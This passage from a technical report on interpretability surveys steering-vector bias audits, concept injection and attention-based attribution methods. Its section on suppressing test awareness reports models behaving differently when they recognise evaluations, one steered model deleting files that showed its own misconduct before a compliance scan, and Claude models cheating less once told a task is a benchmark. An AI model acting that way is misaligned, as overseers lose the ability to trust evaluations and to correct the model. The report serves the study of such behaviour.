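*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) adapts this to audit language models for bias. The method runs each input at eleven steering strengths, from $\lambda = -1$ to $\lambda = 1$, and fits a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the sensitivity score. If the probability of a bad credit rating falls steadily from 45% with full steering towards "male" to 35% with full steering towards "female", the slope is −5 percentage points per unit of $\lambda$.

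They also refine the basic recipe. Their vectors give more weight to texts that the model itself links strongly with one group. Before steering, they remove whatever the activation already contains in the concept's direction, so that every input starts from the same neutral point:

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat{v} + \lambda v$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, and $\rho$ is how far $h$ is from the average for neutral texts, measured along $\hat{v}$. The length of $v$ is chosen so that the range from −1 to 1 matches the range of signal found in the model on a separate set of texts.

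### An audit of four kinds of decision

Cyberey and colleagues compared steering with a standard black-box test on four simulated tasks:

| Task | What the model decides | What the black-box test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Whether to convict, and whether to impose life or death, given only something the defendant said | Dialect of the statement |
| Credit scoring | Whether a German bank customer is a good or bad risk, for 1,000 profiles | Stated gender |
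| Admissions | Whether to admit an applicant, given grades, activities and recommendation letters | First name |
| Medicine | Which of four answers to an exam question about a patient is right | Stated gender or ethnicity |

The researchers used three general models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B) and three specialised ones (Saul-7B for law, Fin-Llama3 for finance and Med-Llama3 for medicine). They derived the gender vector from sentences ChatGPT had written to reflect common gender stereotypes, and the race vector from texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, the two dialects in the trial task.

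In admissions and medicine, both methods showed little bias, with most gaps under one point, so steering does not always show bias. In credit scoring, when the profile stated a gender, Llama-3.1-8B gave men a probability of bad credit only 0.7 points higher than it gave women, but the steering slope was 5.1 points in the same direction.

The largest disagreements were about convictions. In the table below, a positive number means more convictions for black speakers, or a rise in convictions as steering moves towards "black". The last two columns use race vectors from different data.

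| Model | Black-box, dialect | Black-box, race named | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

### What it means to "depend on race"

A black-box gap is the effect of changing a word or a dialect, while a slope is the effect of moving one unit along a two-unit scale, so the two are in different units. For Llama-3.1-8B on credit scoring, the two results would agree exactly if replacing "male" with "female" in a profile moved the activation by 0.14 units. The black-box test would then be right about that word, and steering would also show that a stronger signal of gender could have a larger effect.

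Cyberey and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the stated gender in the credit profiles with first names. When they used only the most strongly male and female names, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B grew from 0.7 to 4.3 points, close to the steering result. Fin-Llama3 had appeared to rate women as worse credit risks when the profile stated gender, but names and steering both showed a bias against men.

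This is good evidence that steering revealed a real bias in credit scoring. But testing names requires only queries, so an auditor who thought of it could have found the same bias without access to the model's internals. Steering gave a reason to look further after the first black-box test found almost nothing.

A second check asked whether steering disturbed anything besides gender. For each other variable in the profile, such as credit history, they computed a first-order Sobol' index, which is the share of the variation in the output that the variable accounts for by itself:

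$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

Steering changed the main indices by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating the gender and 0.07 for adding names. So credit history and employment affected the model's output about as much as before. But this check would miss some side effects. If the gender vector also encoded some information about wealth and lowered every applicant's probability of bad credit by the same five percentage points, none of the indices would change, because they are based on variance, which adding a constant does not affect.

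The evidence on convictions is weaker, since the names check covered only credit scoring. For Saul-7B, the second race vector, which came from texts that people wrote as themselves or in the persona of someone of another race, gives a slope of 4.6 instead of 19.7. Cyberey and colleagues think this is probably because the two vectors come from different layers and have different scales. Both vectors give the same direction of effect in all four models and nearly the same size in the other three, but the 20-point figure is not a reliable measure of racial bias in Saul-7B.

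The results for named race are harder to reconcile with the steering results. When the prompt described the speaker as black, all four models convicted less often, by 6 to 15 points. If each model had a single internal quantity for race that raised the conviction rate, naming a black speaker should have raised it too. Cyberey and colleagues take the conflict between the two black-box tests as a sign that such tests are unreliable. But both tests may be accurate if the models respond differently to a stated race than to a way of speaking, perhaps because training made them cautious when race is stated.

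Steering supports the narrower claim that the conviction rate depends on a direction in the activations that separates texts in the two dialects. This direction may include informality as well as race. Whether black defendants would fare worse depends on how far real statements move the activations along this direction, and on what else those statements change. When the dialect itself changed, three of the four models convicted speakers of African American Language slightly less often. A regulator who cares about how a model treats people would need to find realistic inputs that produce the harm, as the names did in the credit case.

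### Suppressing the signs of a test

Developers test whether a model behaves safely by putting it in invented situations. If the model can tell that a situation is a test, good behaviour there may not carry over to real use. A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it can tell. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned this unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

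Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to rerun tests with the model's internal representation of being tested switched off. The researchers built some vectors from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and took others from sparse autoencoder features. They steered the model away from each vector during the tests.

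The main test had 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company, finds evidence of its own misconduct, and can delete the files before a compliance scan. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios and mentioned that it might be in a test in more than 80. Every vector reduced these mentions. Some also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, and in one case the model deleted the files. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% without any steering.

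Any strong disturbance might make a model behave worse, so the researchers also steered away from ten random features, which caused no misbehaviour. This is a good control for the other features, which had the same length, but a weaker one for the vectors built from contrasting prompts, whose lengths varied. The file deletion happened under steering with one of these vectors. Anthropic notes that the model did not reason about the deletion in its reply, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios, and that steering may simply have degraded its reasoning.

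The effect also depended on the scenario. Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in 50 tests of whether the model would sabotage research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. Steering had larger effects on a version of the model from partway through training.

A vector could also combine the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well, in which case removing it would cause misbehaviour by removing the second idea. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. To see whether the features matter without steering, the researchers collected 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. So they probably have some influence in normal runs, though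 most of the variation in misbehaviour has other causes.

Work on other models gives more reason for caution about what such vectors contain:

- *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with features for scheming and with features for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. Both increased signs of test awareness by similar amounts, so the effect of a vector does not reveal which concept is responsible.
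- *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen3-30B-Thinking both towards and away from test awareness. If one direction raised self-preserving answers, one would expect the other to lower them. Both lowered them, from 33.2% to 27.0% and 22.4%, although this model's results varied a lot. In a second model, suppressing test awareness made almost no difference.
- Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in words. They then tried ten directions associated with test awareness, along with other internal methods, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

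Steering may suppress test awareness even when researchers fail to detect that awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that whether a model represents a test internally, mentions it and acts on it are related but separate. The effect of steering also varied with the layer and the stage of training, so finding no effect at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the company as finding "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour in that model. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppression made Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by the model's internals, with only modest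 effects on behaviour so far.

The size of the effect is less clear for the newest models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked the idea of a test to something the model did. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

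Researchers can answer part of the question with queries. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that added one line to a task on which Claude models tend to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This clearly shows that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told about a test. The reverse experiment is harder to do with a prompt, because a scenario can still look like a test even when the prompt says it isn't one. Researchers can use steering to try to remove the model's suspicion without changing the text, but this may have side effects. The 8–9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore evidence that its perfect score depended partly on recognising tests, not an estimate of how often it misbehaves in real use.

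### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Testing whether a model can report on its own internal state also requires changing activations. Conversation alone isn't enough, because a convincing report may still be wrong. To check a report, the experimenter has to know the model's actual state, which they can do by setting it themselves.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concept directions to a model's activations, a method called concept injection. He made vectors for 50 random words by recording the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and, if so, what the thought was about. He added a vector while the model answered in some trials and added nothing in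 others.

To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, report that the model noticed a thought, and name the right concept. The report also had to come before the concept word. This order matters because steering makes the word more likely to appear anyway. A model could output "ocean" because of the vector, then infer from its own answer that someone had injected a thought about the ocean.

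At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". It did not say "yes" more often, so the vectors were not simply making it more agreeable. To test whether the model might claim to notice a thought only so that it could talk about the concept, he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

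The model's ability to notice an injected concept is unreliable and depends on the strength of the injection. The model usually noticed nothing when the injection was too weak, but when it was too strong, the concept dominated its response and the text was sometimes garbled, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied noticing any thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

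Random vectors also sometimes caused the model to report a thought, but they had to be much stronger, and even then they succeeded in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as normal ones, although the words the model named followed no clear pattern. Some of the successes may therefore come from a general sensitivity to disturbance, with the vector then making the right word easy to produce.

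The question also primes the model to look for something odd. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Ordinary use never involves injected vectors, so the 20% success rate in detecting them does not show how often a model's reports about its normal states are accurate.

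In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say it, without asking it to look for injected thoughts. The model normally called the word an accident, but when he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept it as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations.

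## Reading, blocking and rescaling attention

When Lindsey injected "bread" into earlier activations, only attention could carry the effect to the model's later answer, because no other part of a transformer moves information between positions. Attention weights therefore seem to record where a model got its information. The model computes them in every run, and anyone who can read activations can display them as a heat map over the text. Reading them is also the clearest example of a method that depends on one architecture, since a model without attention heads has no attention weights to display.

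Let $q$ be the query at the current position, and let $k_j$ and $v_j$ be the key and the value at position $j$. If queries and keys contain $d$ numbers each, a head's weights and output are

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j.$$

Suppose a model that classifies reviews reads "The food stank". One of its heads has $d = 4$, and its dot products at the last word are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing these by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives the scores in the table. The fourth column shows how much each value vector would add to the logit for "negative" if it received all the attention.

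| Token | Score | Weight | Effect of value at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| food | 0 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 |
| stank | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |

"The" receives two-thirds of the attention but contributes only 0.07 of the 0.47 total, because its value vector has little effect on the logit. A heat map of the attention weights would therefore be misleading, since it would highlight "The".

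A large attention weight can also be unimportant because the model has another route to the same information. In GPT-2 small, for example, the name mover heads attend strongly to the right name, but backup heads can supply it without them. After the first layer, each position also holds information from other words, so attention to the position of "food" may pick up information about "The".

Attention weights also don't show how the model uses what it attends to. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, the average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed.

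### The debate over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the heat maps on about ten datasets for text classification, question answering and inference. Most of their models were recurrent networks, rather than transformers, that read the text in both directions and then combined the results with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

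The study compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation. For film reviews, attention had a correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.3 with deletion. For newsgroup posts, all the correlations were below 0.15. With a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients rose to around 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that the low correlations arise partly because a recurrent network's state at one word also describes the words around it, so attention to that state isn't attention to that word alone.

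Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights directly. Shuffling them at random often made almost no difference to the prediction, even when one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output nearly the same. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model's score stayed at 0.01. They concluded that one can't say "waste" was responsible for the score. Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. When the model had predicted diabetes, changing its attention changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

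Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. They pointed out that a trained part of the model computes the weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, without showing that any model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only one. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so many sets of weights can produce the same single score.

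They first trained models with equal attention weights on every word. On the two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (from 0.964 to 0.960, and from 0.942 to 0.934). Changing attention will have little effect on a model that hardly needs it for a task, so these datasets are a poor test. On the diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to imitate the original's outputs while attending to different words. They succeeded, although the weights could not move as far from the originals as those that Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time. To check whether the new weights were as good as the old, they gave each set to a simple network that sees every word in isolation and must combine them using the weights supplied. Its F1 scores were:

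| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. On both sets of reviews, the alternative weights performed worse than weighting all words equally.

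This counters the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they explain a particular prediction. The shuffling experiment is harder to dismiss than the search for alternatives because it intervenes on the model whose prediction is in question. If that model gives the same answer whichever words receive the attention, the attention pattern did not determine the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly agree. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which matches what produced the output, and they say their results should make anyone who wants faithful explanations from attention weights cautious.

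### Multiplying by the gradient

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the faithfulness of attention by setting chosen weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training. According to Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Serrano and Smith found that multiplying each weight by its gradient ranked words better than the weight alone.

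In the example, the fourth column of the table gives the gradient of the logit with respect to each weight (0.1, −1 and 2). The last column gives the product, which is highest for "stank".

The gradient can also be positive or negative, whereas attention weights are never negative and so can't mark a word as evidence against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the part of the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident, as it should if that part supported the prediction. The model became more confident in 31% of cases for restaurant and business reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about images. When they ranked parts of the input by weight times gradient instead, the figures fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. This method still did worse on transformers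 than on simpler attention models, and adding layers made nearly every method worse.

More recent work builds on this product. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, took the attention that BERT's classification token pays to each word. This is a special token whose final vector the classifier reads. They multiplied the weights by the gradients, with negative gradients set to zero, and averaged over all heads and layers. They then measured how much the model's confidence fell when they removed the top-ranked words, so a higher number is better:

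| Ranking method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention alone | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP (many queries) | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention times gradient came close to SHAP or beat it, using one forward and one backward pass. SHAP did better on the long reviews by another measure, which is how well the top-ranked words alone preserve the prediction.

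Eggen and colleagues compute Shapley values from attention, but in the version that performed best, the Shapley step leaves the words' scores unchanged. They define the value of a set of words as the sum of the words' scores, so each word adds the same amount to every set, and averaging over the sets returns its original score, as they acknowledge. The Shapley formula has a real effect in the versions that also count attention between pairs of words, but those versions performed worse. The best version's improvement over plain attention therefore comes from the gradient.

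Eggen and colleagues also combined attention with Kim and colleagues' concept sensitivity score, multiplying each image patch's sensitivity to a concept such as "stripes" by the attention the patch received. The results differ from the original score, but they concede that neither can serve as ground truth, so there's no evidence yet that attention makes concept scores more accurate.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) replaced such formulas with a small trained network. For each word, the network takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer and predicts whether people would mark that word as a reason for the label. Mihaila trained it on two tasks and tested it on a third. For hate speech, its F1 score for agreement with people was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of thirteen other methods.

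Training an explainer to match human judgement improves plausibility but could make faithfulness worse. Suppose a hate-speech classifier reacts to a dialect rather than to insults. The explainer would be rewarded for highlighting the insults, which would hide the fault an auditor is looking for. Mihaila argues that agreement with people is the more principled measure, because tests of faithfulness delete words and so feed the model unnatural text. Those tests do have that weakness, but agreement with people measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

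Attention weights alone therefore remain a poor guide to which inputs produced an output, though some researchers still use them as a partial one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) shows which sentences of a legal case a model attended to, then checks the result by deleting those sentences and running the model again, which requires only query access.

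### Following attention through the layers

A single layer's weights miss information that reaches the output through intermediate positions. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds up the paths. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, rollout first averages each layer's weight matrix $A^{(l)}$ with the identity matrix $I$:

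$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

If "stank" gives "food" a weight of 0.8 in the second layer, and "food" gives "The" a weight of 0.5 in the first, the method halves both weights, so this path adds $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$ to the influence of "The" on "stank". The method ignores value vectors and MLP layers. It also produces the same map for every output, so it can't separate evidence for "negative" from evidence for "positive".

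Relevance propagation avoids that last problem because it starts from a chosen output. But attention multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input, and the basic LRP rule doesn't specify how to divide credit between them. One option is to treat the weights as constants and pass all the relevance back through the values. A word that only affects where a head attends then gets no credit. In the sentence about Mary and John, the second "John" would get no credit for redirecting the name movers.

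AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) divides the relevance equally between the value vector and the attention weight. In the review example, half of the 0.49 from "stank" would go back through its value vector and half through its weight, and from there through the softmax to the queries and keys. This takes one backward pass, but each type of operation needs its own rule, which ties the method closely to the architecture. Like other forms of LRP, AttnLRP does not guarantee implementation invariance.

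### Blocking attention

Rollout and AttnLRP both calculate scores from an ordinary run. Researchers can also remove a connection to find out what it does. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and colleagues blocked chosen positions from attending to others by setting the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes the attention weight zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one.

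For a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is in", a researcher can stop the last position from attending to "Eiffel Tower" in a few neighbouring layers, measure how much the probability of "Paris" drops, and repeat this in later layers. Geva and colleagues found that the last position takes in information from the relation words ("is in") first and from the subject later. Deleting words from the prompt could not have revealed this order, because a deleted word is missing from every layer.

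The growth of the other weights makes a result harder to interpret. If someone blocks attention to "The" in the review example, "stank" gets 73% of the attention and "food" 27%, and the head's contribution to "negative" rises from 0.47 to 1.19. "The" had contributed +0.07, but it also lowered the total by taking attention from "stank". A token's contribution in a normal run is therefore different from the effect of its presence on the total, and in this example the first is positive and the second is negative.

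### AtMan

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) uses rescaled attention to attribute a model's output to its input tokens. For one token at a time, it multiplies the attention scores that the token receives by 0.1, in every head and layer, and records how much the loss (the negative log probability of the output) rises. Given "Ben likes to eat burgers and", the model's loss for "fries" was 1.72, a probability of 18%, and suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect.

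Blocking attention to each token in turn takes one forward pass per token, just as deleting each token would. In the kind of transformer that generates text, a token cannot affect the rest of the computation if no later position can attend to it in any head or layer. Blocking a token everywhere is therefore equivalent to deleting it and leaving a gap in the position numbering. Blocking reveals more than deletion only when it is selective, as in the experiments by Geva and colleagues.

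AtMan is not selective, so any advantage must come from its other features. It weakens a token without removing it, which may disturb the model less, and it keeps the other tokens in their places. It can also suppress similar tokens together. If a panda covers twenty patches of an image, removing one leaves nineteen, and the model can still identify the panda. AtMan compares the patches' embeddings and weakens every patch that closely resembles the chosen one. This improved its results on images, where completely blocking single patches always did worse than partly suppressing groups. Deiseroth and colleagues did not report a direct comparison with deleting words from a text.

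Only the differences between scores affect attention, so multiplying a token's score does not always suppress the token. "Food" has a score of 0 in the example, so multiplying it by 0.1 changes nothing, although the word receives 9% of the attention. A score of −2 would rise to −0.2, and the token would get more attention. We could also subtract 2 from all three scores without changing the model's output for any input, but AtMan would then have no effect on "The". AtMan therefore violates implementation invariance. Adding a negative constant to a token's scores instead would fix this. Deiseroth and colleagues tried adding a constant and found it slightly better for single tokens and slightly worse for groups.

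The main tests of AtMan used models with 6 billion parameters. On questions about a paragraph, 73.7% of AtMan's attribution fell on the words people had labelled as the answer, compared with 72.7% for the best gradient-based method and 23.1% for a version of rollout adapted to such models. On images, 65.5% fell on the labelled object, compared with 60.5% for integrated gradients. These scores are a valid measure of attribution only if the model relied on the same words or pixels that people marked.

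Memory use was the stronger argument for AtMan in 2023. AtMan used little more memory than an ordinary forward pass, while the leading gradient-based method needed over twice as much and could not handle a model with 34 billion parameters within 80 gigabytes. However, AtMan took about ten times as long. These figures reflect the hardware and software of 2023, but the method inherently saves memory by taking more time.

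Deiseroth and colleagues call AtMan architecture-agnostic because it worked on several kinds of transformer. In this report's terms, it is architecture-aware, and it works only on models with attention.

### Three measurements of the same reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, we can also ask how much each sentence of the reasoning matters. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured this in three ways on the same texts, which makes it a rare direct comparison of black-box and internal methods. It used a version of Qwen-14B trained to reason and ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The texts were one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences.

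The black-box method is resampling. To test a sentence $S$, the researchers cut the text off just before it, let the model write 100 new continuations, and keep those that begin with a sentence $T$ of clearly different meaning. They compare the final answers $A'$ in these with the answers $A$ in 100 continuations that include $S$:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

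Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero if they are identical.

An older black-box test stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. This test and resampling rate different sentences as important. For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts five digits of four bits each, which makes 20, but the answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. Suppose it then writes that it should check by converting the number to decimal. If it has to answer immediately, it may still say 20, so the sentence seems unimportant, but if it can continue, that sentence may lead it to 19. Consistent with this, Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations mattered most when they forced an early answer, while plans and expressions of doubt mattered most under resampling.

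The second method reads attention. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's weights over pairs of sentences and looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. They called these receiver heads and used the 16 most concentrated of the model's 1,920 heads. The heads that concentrated their attention this way were fairly consistent between the two halves of the problems (a correlation of 0.67). Receiver heads also tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, though randomly chosen heads reached 0.45. Removing receiver heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. Receiver heads, like resampling, highlighted plans and expressions of doubt.

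For the third measurement, the researchers blocked all later attention to one sentence and recorded how much the model's predictions changed for each word in the sentences after it. The later text stays fixed, so this method aims to isolate one sentence's direct effect on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

| Methods compared | Average rank correlation |
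|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Blocking and resampling | 0.20 |
| Blocking and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

Blocking and resampling were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But a correlation of 0.2 is too low for one method to replace another. The methods agree much more closely on which kinds of sentence tend to matter than on which particular sentence mattered in a given solution.

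When the methods disagree, resampling is more likely to be right about the final answer, because the model only continues text in its normal way. Bogdan and colleagues used it to check blocking, which might put the model into an abnormal state. But blocking takes much less compute. For an average solution of about 4,200 tokens, resampling at every sentence means generating some 30 million tokens, while blocking each sentence in turn means processing about 600,000. Because this kind of blocking covers every head and layer, though, someone who can see the model's output probabilities could get nearly the same measurement by deleting the sentence and leaving the rest of the text in place.

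## When a change inside the model gives a false explanation

When an engineer sets $u$ to 5 and leaves $v$ at 2, the lender's program enters a state that no application could produce. If the program only computes $3u$, this doesn't mislead the engineer. But suppose it also contains an old fraud check that sets the score to zero whenever $u$ and $v$ differ. The check never affects a real applicant, because the two numbers always match. But whenever the engineer changes only one of them, the score drops to zero, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the program uses both numbers to score ordinary applicants.

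Researchers can make similar mistakes about neural networks. This casts doubt on the third premise, that they can answer questions about how a model computes by intervening on its internals.

### States that no ordinary input produces

An off-distribution state is an internal state that a model does not reach on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching easily creates such states. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and its values for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first number from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. With enough patches, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.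 Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods moved real models' activations away from their natural distribution: adding a difference between means, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching directions found by distributed alignment search.

They then built a small network to show how this can produce a false explanation. Four numbers feed three hidden ReLU units, and the network answers A if the units sum to more than zero and B otherwise. There are two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input. The steering vector is the average A state minus the average B state.

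| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering makes the network answer A for both kinds of B input. For the first kind, it works through unit 3, which is zero for every natural input. For the second, it works through unit 1, which some A inputs also use. Someone who looked only at the answers would think that steering had revealed how the network normally recognises A.

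A side effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version, the network receives a separate context signal and can also answer C. After steering, the first kind of B input still gives A if the signal is below 0.75. If the signal is between 0.75 and 1, the same input gives C, although a signal of that size would never produce C in an ordinary run. To rule out such effects, a researcher would have to test every context.

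Whether an off-distribution state matters depends on the claim. If the later weights multiply the unusual part of an activation by zero, that part cannot affect the output. A steering experiment also shows that adding the vector turns B into A, and someone who only wants to control the model may not need to know more. The experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when nobody adds the vector.

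Researchers can also try to keep their interventions closer to natural states. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. On artificial data, training with this penalty alone cut a measure of the distance from natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while predictions stayed more than 99% accurate. The directions that caused less divergence also tended to work better on classes the search had not seen. But a hidden route may still be active even when the distance is smaller, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

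The software library *reward-lens* (2026) warns users when a patched activation is far from its component's usual values. It labels the patch probably spurious if its effect is at least a tenth of the one under study, and harmless otherwise. The warning is useful, but the labels are unreliable because a correct patch to an important component will also have a large effect, and the example with the context signal shows that a patch with no visible effect may still matter elsewhere.

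### The same complaint against black-box methods

Black-box methods create unnatural conditions too. Occlusion deletes words and leaves text that nobody would write. To explain a prediction about a six-year-old patient, a Shapley method may need the model's output for a six-year-old who has smoked for thirty years. That output may have little to do with how the model reached its prediction for the real patient.

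Black-box methods have one advantage over changing a model's internals, which is that even a strange input shows how the unaltered model behaves, and somebody might one day send that input. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that removing a component may create internal states that no input could produce, in which case the result describes an altered model.

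Internal methods can, however, make narrower changes than black-box methods, such as replacing the signal for a name's position without changing any words in the sentence. A researcher with internal access can also compare the altered activations with thousands of natural ones, whereas a black-box tester has to guess which inputs the model will process abnormally. The risk of a false explanation is therefore a good reason to check internal findings against ordinary runs, but not a reason to prefer black-box methods in general.

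### Later layers that make up for a loss

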